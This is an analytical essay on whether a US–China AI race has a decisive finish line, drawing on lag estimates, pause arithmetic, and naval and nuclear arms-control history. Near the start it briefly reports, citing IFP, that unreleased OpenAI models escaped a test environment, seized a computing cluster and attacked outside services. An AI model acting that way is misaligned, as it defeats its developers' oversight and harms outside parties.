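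Anthropic argues that a large lead would give the leader time for safety work, whereas companies in a neck-and-neck race feel pressure to skip precautions. But Katzke and Futerman expect a rival that sees itself losing to consider a pre-emptive attack. The rival would stay peaceful if it thought it could still win, but that requires a close race, which leaves the leader no extra time for safety. Anthropic's scenario assumes that an overwhelming American advantage would deter China. Neither side can test its assumption yet, because no country has had such a lead in AI.

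No country has superintelligence yet, but companies already have trouble controlling much weaker systems. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. This was far from a permanent loss of control.

### Whether automated research speeds itself up

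People who expect a permanent winner and people who expect an endless race disagree mostly about what happens once AI does the research. Suppose that each time a model's capability doubles, its copies do twice as much research per month, but each doubling takes more work than the last because researchers find the easy improvements first.

If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, it takes three quarters as long. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months. If the work triples each time, the intervals grow to 18 and then 27 months. The dividing line is where the work exactly doubles each time, which keeps the intervals at 12 months.

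Suppose a follower is on the same path, always exactly six months behind. In both cases, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower when the leader completes its first doubling. If progress accelerates, the leader is about ten times as capable by its ninth doubling, less than four years after the start. If progress slows, the leader is only about 1.2 times as capable after nearly five years. The gap in capability can therefore grow or shrink even when the lag in months stays constant.

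*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that rate, the two-year lead that Anthropic hopes for would equal twenty years of ordinary progress.

Limited supplies of chips and electricity could prevent this acceleration. Copies of a model can write code and propose ideas, but they need computing power to run experiments. If each doubling of capability takes 1.5 times as much work as the last but, for lack of chips, makes research only 1.4 times as fast, each doubling will take slightly longer than the one before, so progress will slow. Arbel and Tokson expect something like this. They note that performance has risen by roughly equal steps each time developers multiplied their computing power,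 and they think China may have the advantage in electricity.

However, a chip bottleneck doesn't necessarily help the follower. If neither country's research can speed itself up without more chips, the country with more chips stays ahead. That would look like Anthropic's durable lead without the explosive growth, and it would last as long as the lead in manufacturing.

There is strong evidence that AI is taking over research tasks. IFP reports that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, has been doubling about every seven months. Given the same fixed time, Anthropic's models now outperform people at making AI training run faster. In a separate project, Anthropic had its models propose and test their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers over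 a similar period of five to seven days. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has published a simple forecast in which models do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have given 2028 as the date for full automation.

The evidence that this makes AI improve faster is weaker. In Anthropic's own tests, its recent Mythos models were on a steeper trend than their predecessors, but the research group Epoch AI found no recent speed-up in its independent tests as of August 2026. IFP also thinks full automation might only keep progress going at its present rate. Companies might run short of data, or skills that models learn on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier ones. The work that people still do would also limit the speed-up. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research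 would go at most ten times as fast.

AI now helps to build AI, so recursive self-improvement is no longer hypothetical in that sense, but nobody has shown that it compounds strongly enough to produce a permanent winner.

### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of the gap between America and China use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese, while the leading American companies keep their models closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on an index of general capability and found when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, because a model's lag grows by a day each day until its successor appears. Amazon's Ergo,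 the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

These lags have not changed much over time. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Four months corresponded to roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. Firefox developer Mozilla, which advocates open models, also found a lag of about four months when it compared the length of tasks that models could complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

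The gap is wider in some areas that matter to governments. Epoch AI's index of hacking and cybersecurity skills put open-weight models six to seven months behind in October 2026 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months with slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

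The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. If so, the smaller figures understate how far behind open models are.

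La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA* (2026) reports that Chinese models as a whole have had an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four, according to Epoch AI. All of these figures describe publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If automated research decides the race, the relevant models are the private ones, which outsiders can't easily measure.

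### What a pause would cost

According to Kumari, Amodei accepts that America's lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow down by themselves. With a lead of three to seven months, if American companies stopped completely and Chinese companies carried on at the same speed, the Chinese companies would catch up in three to seven months.

| Length of the American halt | Starting lead of 3 months | Starting lead of 7 months |
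|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | about 1½ months ahead | about 5½ months ahead |
| Six months | 3 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| Two years | 21 months behind | 17 months behind |

On any of these estimates, America would still lead after a six-week pause. A six-month pause would use up most or all of that lead, and a two-year pause would leave America far behind.

But Chinese companies probably couldn't keep the same speed, because part of it comes from following American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to avoid the wind. They distil American models, adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work, and draw on the same ideas. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. During an American halt there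 would be fewer new models to learn from, so a six-month pause should shrink the American lead by less than six months, though a two-year halt would last longer than even a 14-month lead.

A developer that slows down loses less ground than one that stops. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power used for the last, so a lab that gave up a large share of its chips would fall behind less than one might think. For example, a lab that normally quadruples its computing power every year would fall six months behind schedule if it gave up half. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer before release might not shrink the lead over China at all, since Chinese companies would have to wait for them too, although capability inside American labs would keep growing.

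Catching up after a pause should also be easier than the table suggests. The leaks that let DeepSeek match o1 in four months would help American companies too, if Chinese companies kept publishing their models, but Anthropic reports that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best ones private. America would still have more chips after a six-month pause, though this is less certain for a two-year pause.

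This makes the first claim about open-ended races, that a competitor who falls behind can catch up, fairly convincing for pauses of weeks or a few months. The claim is much less convincing if automated research starts to accelerate. A six-month lag would then be a much bigger disadvantage than it is now, so the best time for a long unilateral pause would be before the acceleration began.

### Racing because the end is uncertain

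A government can think the race probably has no end and still act as if it does. Suppose an ordinary lag would do it 1 unit of harm, and a lag that gave a rival a decisive advantage would do it 100. A 5% chance of the decisive lag would then add about 5 units to the expected harm, five times the harm of an ordinary lag. Arbel and Tokson could therefore persuade such a government that they were very likely right, and its policy would barely change.

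The same arithmetic applies to loss of control. If racing adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster whose loss is also 100, the two risks cancel out. The risks are also linked. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which makes control harder. An official who becomes more worried that China could win outright should therefore also worry more about losing control of an American system, but officials who talk about winners and losers seldom do.

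Governments are also unsure who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability as they would count planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and each believe it would win a war. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make them quicker to act in a crisis. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo worries most about the belief that the other side is ahead. He thinks this belief could lead either government to consider attacking data centres. He also thinks Beijing might move against Taiwan, where a single company makes the most advanced AI chips, if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence.

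These are predictions about how leaders would think, and there is little evidence that Chinese leaders think this way. Triolo wrote in 2025 that officials in Beijing knew of the American belief in a decisive advantage but had probably not thought through its implications. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. American talk of a finish line could change that, and Arbel and Tokson warn that each government's investment would then give the other new evidence of a race.

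## Battleships, 1906 to 1936

Before the First World War, Britain and Germany competed to build capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more thinly armoured battle cruisers. Prasad and Welch use this as their example of a race with no end. Britain tried several times to slow it and failed. Yet in 1922 Britain and four other powers agreed to start almost no new capital ships for ten years, and they kept the agreement. Neither race had a finish line, so something else must explain why the attempts to slow the first one failed and the 1922 agreement held.

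### How HMS Dreadnought reset the race

Germany began its build-up with navy laws in 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted two capital ships for every three British ones, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). He thought this would make war so risky for Britain that it would accept Germany as an equal world power.

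In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which carried ten 12-inch guns and made every earlier battleship obsolete. Britain had far more of these older battleships than any other country. *Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958) cites a naval expert's estimate that Britain had to write off 75 warships and Germany only 28.

The Royal Navy had traditionally avoided any design that would make its own ships obsolete, while standing ready to outbuild a rival who introduced one. This policy nearly failed against France, which drew level in fast steam battleships by 1858. In May 1861 France had 15 ironclads built or under construction to Britain's seven, and Britain did not regain a clear lead until 1866. Admiral John Fisher, who proposed the new type of ship in 1904, was convinced that some navy would soon build one whatever Britain did. The United States authorised two similar ships in March 1905. Fisher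 preferred to go first, and Huntington thinks he was right.

Huntington, a political scientist, distinguished between arms races in quantity and in quality. In a race in quantity, countries build more of the same weapon. He compared this to a marathon of unknown length, in which the country with more resources and determination pulls ahead and the other rarely catches up. In a race in quality, countries replace their weapons with better ones, which he compared to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line. Rival scientists tend to solve the same problem at about the same time, and a new weapon takes years to produce in large numbers, so each innovation lets the competitors start again nearly level. Huntington concluded that if innovation is fast enough, arms races keep restarting and never end.

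The Dreadnought case only partly fits. Germany had 41% as many of the older battleships as Britain. In the new types, its strength peaked at 64% of Britain's in 1911 and then fell. The fresh start helped Germany, but Britain had the shipyards and money to outbuild it again. Huntington argues that if Germany had introduced a still better type in 1909, Britain could never have established its clear lead. On his account, a follower can hope to catch up at every innovation, so a leader can't relax.

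### The scare of 1909

For decades Britain could wait to see what its rivals did, because its shipyards built faster and would probably finish first even if a rival started earlier. *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, by Seligmann, describes how the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the navy, lost confidence in this advantage. After touring German shipyards in 1906, the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that six of them could each complete an 18,000-ton battleship within two years. Heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls, but Krupp, Germany's main supplier, was visibly enlarging its works.

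Then reports arrived that German yards had been collecting materials in November 1908 for ships they were not due to begin until April 1909. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts (capital ships of the new type) by the spring of 1912. It now feared that Germany would have 17, or even 21, to Britain's 18. The previous year's budget had paid for two new dreadnoughts. The public demanded eight, and after months of argument the government agreed to build them all, including four it had first planned to build only if the reports proved true.

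Britain spent heavily to avoid falling behind, but Germany did not speed up in the end. Seligmann nevertheless defends the Admiralty, arguing that much of its information was accurate and that it was not inventing a threat to get more money. A capital ship took nearly three years to build, so waiting for proof would have risked a gap that took years to close.

Popular accounts of the race often give misleading ship counts. Prasad and Welch write that by 1908 Germany had four dreadnoughts and Britain two. Those numbers match a single year's row in a table on the History Learning Site. Adding up the earlier years gives nine British ships and four German ones, including three British battle cruisers. Maurer (2014), a historian at the US Naval War College, says that Britain launched 29 capital ships and Germany 17 in the race of 1908 to 1912. The British figure looks too high for those years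 and probably includes the ships launched in 1906 and 1907. The comparison also changes a good deal with what one counts:

| | Britain | Germany | German share of British total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older battleships, 1908 (Huntington) | 63 | 26 | 41% |
| Dreadnoughts launched by the end of 1908 (History Learning Site) | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Dreadnoughts authorised by 1908 (Huntington) | 12 | 9 | 75% |
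| Dreadnoughts feared for spring 1912 (Seligmann) | 18 | 17 to 21 | 94% to 117% |
| Dreadnoughts built or building in 1914 (1914-1918-online) | 45 | 26 | 58% |

### Churchill's naval holiday

Richard Haldane, the British war minister, visited Berlin from 8 to 12 February 1912 to propose limits on both fleets (Sass, *World War I Centennial*). 1914-1918-online concludes that such talks had no chance of succeeding. Britain wanted to keep its superiority at a lower price, while Tirpitz wanted to reduce that superiority and had enough influence to block any deal.

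On 18 March 1912, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany if Germany kept to its existing naval law (*Navy Estimates, 1912-13*). Britain would build two ships for each one that Germany added, and would cut its own programme if Germany made cuts. In his example for 1913, Germany was expected to begin three capital ships and Britain five in response. If Germany took a "holiday" and began none, Britain would begin none either, and Germany would save more than £6 million.

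The plan needed no treaty. Churchill announced how Britain would respond to each German choice, as a player in a repeated game might announce a strategy of punishment and reward. Britain normally started building its ships after Germany had started, so it could make the offer without much fear that Germany would cheat.

Churchill repeated his proposal for a pause on 26 March 1913 and broadened it to all nations. In *Mr. Churchill's Statement*, he argued that naval strength was purely relative. He said a 30-knot ship had no more advantage over a 27-knot ship than a 20-knot ship had over a 17-knot one, though it might cost twice as much. He compared the great powers to half a dozen manufacturers who scrapped their machinery every year without increasing their output or profits. But he also warned that "no one Power can stand still whilst the others are advancing" without soon being outclassed.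 People now make both arguments about an endless AI race. Churchill thought both supported a pause that everyone took together.

Churchill's budget also casts doubt on Huntington's claim that races in quality are fairly cheap because new weapons replace old ones. Huntington pointed out that British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, even though Britain built HMS Dreadnought in that period. By 1913–14 Churchill was asking for £46.3 million, although less dreadnought construction was due than in the year before. He blamed bigger and faster ships, oil fuel, aircraft and wireless, as well as extra sailors, higher prices and delayed work from earlier years.

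### Why Germany refused

In October 1913 Churchill offered to give up four British ships if Germany gave up two. By Maurer's account, this would have saved Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. The offer was fair in terms of relative strength, since taking those ships out of the 1914 totals would have raised German strength from 57.8% to 58.5% of British strength. But Tirpitz had planned for about 67%, and a pause in building would have stopped him from reaching that.

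Germany's leaders also distrusted the offer because it came from the side that was ahead. Huntington thinks most disarmament proposals are moves in the race, made to get the ratio of forces a country wants without building for it. Russia proposed a five-year freeze on military budgets in 1899, when it had the largest army in Europe. The United States readily accepted a six-year holiday in large cruisers in 1936, when it had already started building all it was allowed.

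Tirpitz also had domestic reasons to refuse. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, became the largest party in the German parliament in 1912, and treasury officials wanted to cut his budget. He feared that the one-year holiday would strengthen these opponents and so threaten his whole programme. A halt might also have put shipyard workers out of work. Kaiser Wilhelm II regarded limits on his fleet as an insult and replied that such an arrangement would be possible only between allies. Before accepting any limits, Germany wanted a political understanding with Britain that would improve its strategic position.

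Historians disagree about how seriously Churchill meant the offer. 1914-1918-online dismisses the later talk of naval holidays as propaganda. Maurer thinks Churchill was sincere, and notes that in May 1914 Churchill drew up an agenda for talks that included mutual inspections. But Churchill also told colleagues that he did not expect Germany to agree, and that a refusal would help him defend naval spending against critics in his own party. British diplomats and the Conservative opposition also disliked the idea.

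The naval race slackened after 1912 without an agreement. Tirpitz accepted a ratio of 16 British capital ships to 10 German ones, and Germany shifted money back to the army. This was hardly a gain for peace, since Germany was now racing France and Russia on land.

Germany's navy never matched Britain's, and Britain never attacked, though Prasad and Welch say Germany feared an attack whenever its navy was behind. Some senior British figures talked of destroying the German fleet in harbour, but according to Huntington the government never seriously considered it. So being behind was not always dangerous for Germany. Britain had more to lose from falling behind, because it depended on the sea for food and had only a small army.

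The events that followed give Prasad and Welch better support. 1914-1918-online argues that losing the naval race added to a panic among German elites about Germany's future as a world power, and that this panic was a necessary condition for the risks they took in July 1914. The panic resembles "temporal claustrophobia", though it affected a country that thought it had lost, not one with a brief lead.

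### The Washington treaty

After the war, new naval races were starting between the United States, Britain and Japan. Delegates from these countries, France and Italy met in Washington in November 1921 and signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. The full text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these limits:

| | Capital ships kept at first | Eventual limit on capital ships (tons) | Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) |
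|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The first three limits are in the ratio 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few listed exceptions, nobody could begin building one until 12 November 1931, ten years after the conference opened.

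The American, British and Japanese navies had to dispose of all their other capital ships, finished or not. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the total at more than 1.6 million tons, three times what the United States could keep. The navies had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make these ships useless for war, and 18 months to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets. A government that changed its mind after that would have to build new ships from scratch.

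Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, explains that the exceptions came out of the bargaining. Japan kept its new battleship Mutsu in return for scrapping more of its older ships. To keep the balance, the negotiators then let the United States finish two ships that were more than 90% complete and let Britain, which had none under construction, build two new ones.

### Why the powers could agree

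All five governments wanted to save money, and the treaty's preamble mentions the burden of competition. Huntington considers cost the strongest motive for limiting arms before nuclear weapons existed, if it burdens both sides about equally. His best example is the race between Argentina and Chile, which strained both treasuries. They agreed to limit spending in 1899, began arming again two years later when a border dispute flared up, and made a lasting agreement in 1902 that covered both the border and the ships. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because before 1914 Germany had more trouble than Britain paying for its fleet and still refused a building holiday.

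The Washington negotiators also dealt with relative position, which Churchill had left alone, by writing the ratio into the treaty. Japan accepted three fifths of American tonnage, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines, or in Hong Kong. Without those bases, neither could easily use its full naval strength near Japan. The conference also ended the alliance between Britain and Japan and settled some disputes over China, at least for a time. Huntington doubts that arms limits can work without a wider settlement like this. Germany had wanted one before 1914, but on terms Britain would not accept.

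The Americans also had the advantage of reading Japan's telegrams during the talks. Japan was asking for 70% of American tonnage, but American code-breakers had learned that it would settle for 60% if it had to, so the Americans did not need to hold out to discover how badly Japan wanted a deal.

Compliance was easier to verify than under most arms agreements. The treaty provided no inspectors, but it required each government to tell the others when it laid down and finished a replacement ship, and to report the ship's weight and main dimensions. A battleship sat in a shipyard for years, so the others could notice a violation and respond before the ship gave its builder a lead. Weight was harder to check than the number of ships, and Japan and Italy later built cruisers that exceeded the treaty's weight limit.

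The treaty also had no fixed end date. It would run until the end of 1936 and then continue unless a member had given two years' notice of leaving.

### What the treaty left free

The treaty limited every other warship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but set no limit on how many of these a navy could build. Navies began building cruisers to the maximum size and competing in their number. The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva in 1927 to limit their cruiser fleets, but failed to agree. The Americans wanted parity with Britain at a moderate total, made up largely of big cruisers. The British wanted about 70 cruisers, many of them small, to protect their trade routes. Huntington notes that Britain had long measured its battle fleet against other navies, but based its need for cruisers on the size of its empire. A ratio between navies could therefore settle how many battleships Britain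 should have, but not how many cruisers.

In London in 1930, the powers extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). After eight years and a failed conference, Britain, the United States and Japan also accepted limits on their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, closing the gap left in 1922.

Competition also moved into aircraft carriers, even though the treaty capped them. Each power could convert two hulls due for scrapping into large carriers, and the United States and Japan both did so. Two Japanese conversions, Akagi and Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The powers had put their strictest limits on battleships, which turned out to matter less than carriers. According to an editor's note in Prasad and Welch's article, the relative importance of carriers shocked many people in the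 Second World War.

Huntington thinks this is partly why they could agree. Many Americans already believed in 1922 that the battleship was past its peak. Britain and Germany likewise agreed on the relative size of their navies in 1935, after failing before 1914, because air power now mattered more between them. The drafters at Washington foresaw that technology would change and arranged for a conference after eight years to revise the terms. Any fixed limit on a changing technology, whether missiles or AI, needs a similar provision for revision.

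Huntington believed that races in quantity were more likely than races in quality to end in war, partly because they demand ever greater sacrifices from the public. He therefore thought a cap on numbers was worth having if it pushed rivals towards better weapons, while a ban on a new weapon might push them back towards piling up old ones. He admitted that such generalisations are risky, and he had only about a dozen races to study. His advice would be doubtful for AI in any case, because people who want to slow AI mostly worry about more capable systems. If a cap on the number of data centres made companies work harder on better algorithms, that danger might be as great as before.

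### How the agreement ended

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The ratio was no worse for Japan than it had been in 1922. Huntington attributes Japan's decision to the groups that took control of the country in the early 1930s and would not accept an inferior position. Britain, France and the United States signed a successor in 1936, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps). It kept the exchange of information about new ships but dropped the limits on total fleet size.

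The countries that joined the long pause did not fall hopelessly behind, because they had all stopped together and a new battleship took years to build. Japan began Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937 and completed it only in December 1941. By then the United States had new battleships in service and many more ships under construction.

That American programme may have helped to bring on the war. Huntington sees Japan's attack in 1941 as partly preventive, because Japan was superior in the western Pacific but its leaders could see that American shipbuilding would soon end that lead. This gave them a reason to attack before the United States caught up, as competitors in an open-ended race can. The case supports Prasad and Welch better than their own naval example does, although Japan's lead was in ships in one ocean rather than in a single new technology. That lead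 also owed something to the bargain of 1922, which had kept the United States from fortifying its islands near Japan.

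## Nuclear tests and missiles, 1958 to 2026

Nuclear weapons were much harder to monitor than the battleships limited by the Washington treaty, and the Soviet Union was closed to foreign inspectors. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, and starting in 1972 they agreed to a series of limits on the missiles that carry them.

American arguments about the nuclear test pause resembled today's arguments about AI. In August 1958 Lewis Strauss, who had just left the chairmanship of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged President Eisenhower to keep testing. Eisenhower saw an endless race as a reason to stop. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) includes Strauss's own declassified record, in which Eisenhower replied that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite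 future". A year later New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, called for new tests because "we cannot afford to fall behind", as quoted in Time's *the atom nuclear test debate*.

### A pause that bound nobody

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet government announced it was stopping its tests. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could test in secret. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions as small as five kilotons.

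On 22 August Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to stop nuclear testing for one year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all ran last-minute tests before the talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union continued for a few days afterwards. On 7 November Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said this released the United States from its offer, but it would not resume testing for the time being. The Soviet Union also stopped testing.

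In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume nuclear testing unless the Western powers did, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *ATOM TESTS*. That December, Eisenhower let the American pledge expire. He said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States was free to test but would give notice first, and that it would continue weapons research in the laboratory. So the pause rested on each government's stated intentions, without a treaty or inspectors. It lasted 34 months, although France, which had no part in it, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

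### How the Soviet Union got a head start

By early July 1961, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was trying to force Western troops out of West Berlin. On 5 July he told Chen Yi, China's deputy premier, the Soviet leadership had decided to resume nuclear tests and would probably be ready in six weeks to two months. He said the tests would put pressure on the West and Moscow would blame the imperialists for them. The Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and Chen Yi* (1961) shows that he also wanted a bomb with one and a half times the power for the same weight. When he told his weapons scientists about the decision that month, only Andrei Sakharov openly objected, arguing that new tests would gain little technically and would harm international security (AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*).

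Khrushchev had already decided to test first when he met the American envoy John McCloy on 26 July, but he didn't mention it. He recalled telling President Kennedy, "[If] you begin tests, we will follow you", according to the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961).

The Soviet Union announced its decision to resume testing on 30 August, Washington time, and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. American sensors detected it almost immediately. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. He had wanted it to be bigger than the first Soviet explosion, which American analysts estimated at 100 kilotons or more, but the Atomic Energy Commission couldn't prepare a large test in time. The first American test yielded 2.6 kilotons. By 17 September the Soviet Union had held eleven tests and the United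 States two, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. The Soviet series included more than 40 tests in two months. The United States didn't test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet test.

In his televised address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy said that the Soviet Union's tests had not given it nuclear superiority, but had given its laboratories a mass of data to build on over the next two or three years. American and British experts thought the United States was still ahead overall but could lose its advantage within two or three years if it didn't test in the atmosphere too. It did, and in mid-1962 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, still thought it was ahead. The United States was therefore able to recover after being unprepared for the end of the pause.

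The moratorium had stopped explosions but not preparations, so the first explosion was detected almost instantly, but only after months of secret work. Response time matters as much as detection time, because the side that breaks a pause stays ahead until the other side catches up. For atmospheric tests, the response took nearly eight months. A pause in training AI models could have the same weakness. If one company used the pause to gather the chips, data and code for its next model while another broke up its team, the first would have a head start when the pause ended.

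The United States was also planning to resume testing. In July 1961 Kennedy asked for preparations that would allow tests from 1962, and in early August he told his advisers that they "should clearly resume testing fairly soon". He held back mainly because of world opinion, and Khrushchev resumed testing first.

Kennedy vowed never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium" and said that the United States couldn't keep its laboratories on standby, because top scientists wouldn't concentrate on preparing an experiment that might never take place. He soon retreated from both positions. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would hold no more atmospheric tests as long as others refrained, and he didn't require inspections. After that year's treaty, the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready to resume atmospheric tests until 1993,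 at a total cost of between $1.6 billion and $3 billion. Unlike in 1961, underground tests were continuing, so the weapons laboratories had real work to do in the meantime.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

An atmospheric explosion sends out radioactive debris, pressure waves and radio signals that other countries can detect from far away. An underground explosion mostly shakes the ground, like a small earthquake. American negotiators therefore wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked for about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, later came down to between eight and ten, and by early 1963 had Kennedy's permission to settle for five. Khrushchev, who thought inspectors would be spies, offered two or three.

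Neither side needed perfect detection. Eisenhower had been content with a reasonable chance of catching violations, since that would deter them. But conservative senators and the American military wanted much more certainty, and part of the case for it rested on a mistake. The US Air Force's analysis of data from American underground tests in 1958 suggested that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes that could pass for explosions than the Geneva experts had assumed. Soviet scientists rightly disputed this, but the analysis was so secret that the error took several years to find.

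A better-founded worry came from Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, who showed that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less. In theory, a muffled 100-kiloton explosion might look like one of half a kiloton. But even a 10-kiloton bomb would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, and many officials doubted that anyone could dig one.

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a test ban that left out underground tests, which made inspections unnecessary. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty on condition that the United States kept testing underground and improved its own means of monitoring other countries.

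The usual counts of tests show how completely the competition moved underground:

| | Tests to the end of 1962 | Tests from 1963 | Average per year before | Average per year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 730 (last in 1992) | 17 | 24 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 (last in 1990) | 16 | 18 |

The treaty did little to slow weapons development, but it largely ended fallout from American and Soviet tests. A 2001 American government study tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. China and France never signed and kept testing in the air. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because underground tests cost much more.

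### A ban that never came into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them haven't. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Even so, the treaty had 179 parties by September 2026 (The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026)). Countries conducted more than 2,000 tests before 1996 and have conducted fewer than a dozen since, six of them in North Korea (AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026)).

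This pause has lasted about ten times as long as the one that began in 1958. One reason is better detection. Another is that the United States, as the leader, has had the most to gain from stopping. It has data from more than 1,000 tests, which its laboratories can use in computer simulations, while China has data from only 45. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) said that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. McNamara made a similar argument in 1962, when he advised Kennedy that a complete ban would probably favour the United States. A pause can protect a lead if the leader is also ahead in the work the pause still allows, such as simulations.

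The pause has been less secure since autumn 2025, when President Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that nobody could tell whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights, and that later statements by his vice-president and defence secretary didn't settle it. A Russian deputy foreign minister answered that Russia would test only if the United States did so first, much as the Soviet government had promised in 1959.

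In February 2026 a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that the United States would match the low-yield nuclear tests it accused China and Russia of conducting. His main evidence was a magnitude 2.75 tremor in China on 22 June 2020, which he thought was an explosion muffled by a large cavity. China denied the accusation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). The test-ban treaty's monitors detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test either, but they can only detect explosions equal to about 500 tons of TNT or more.

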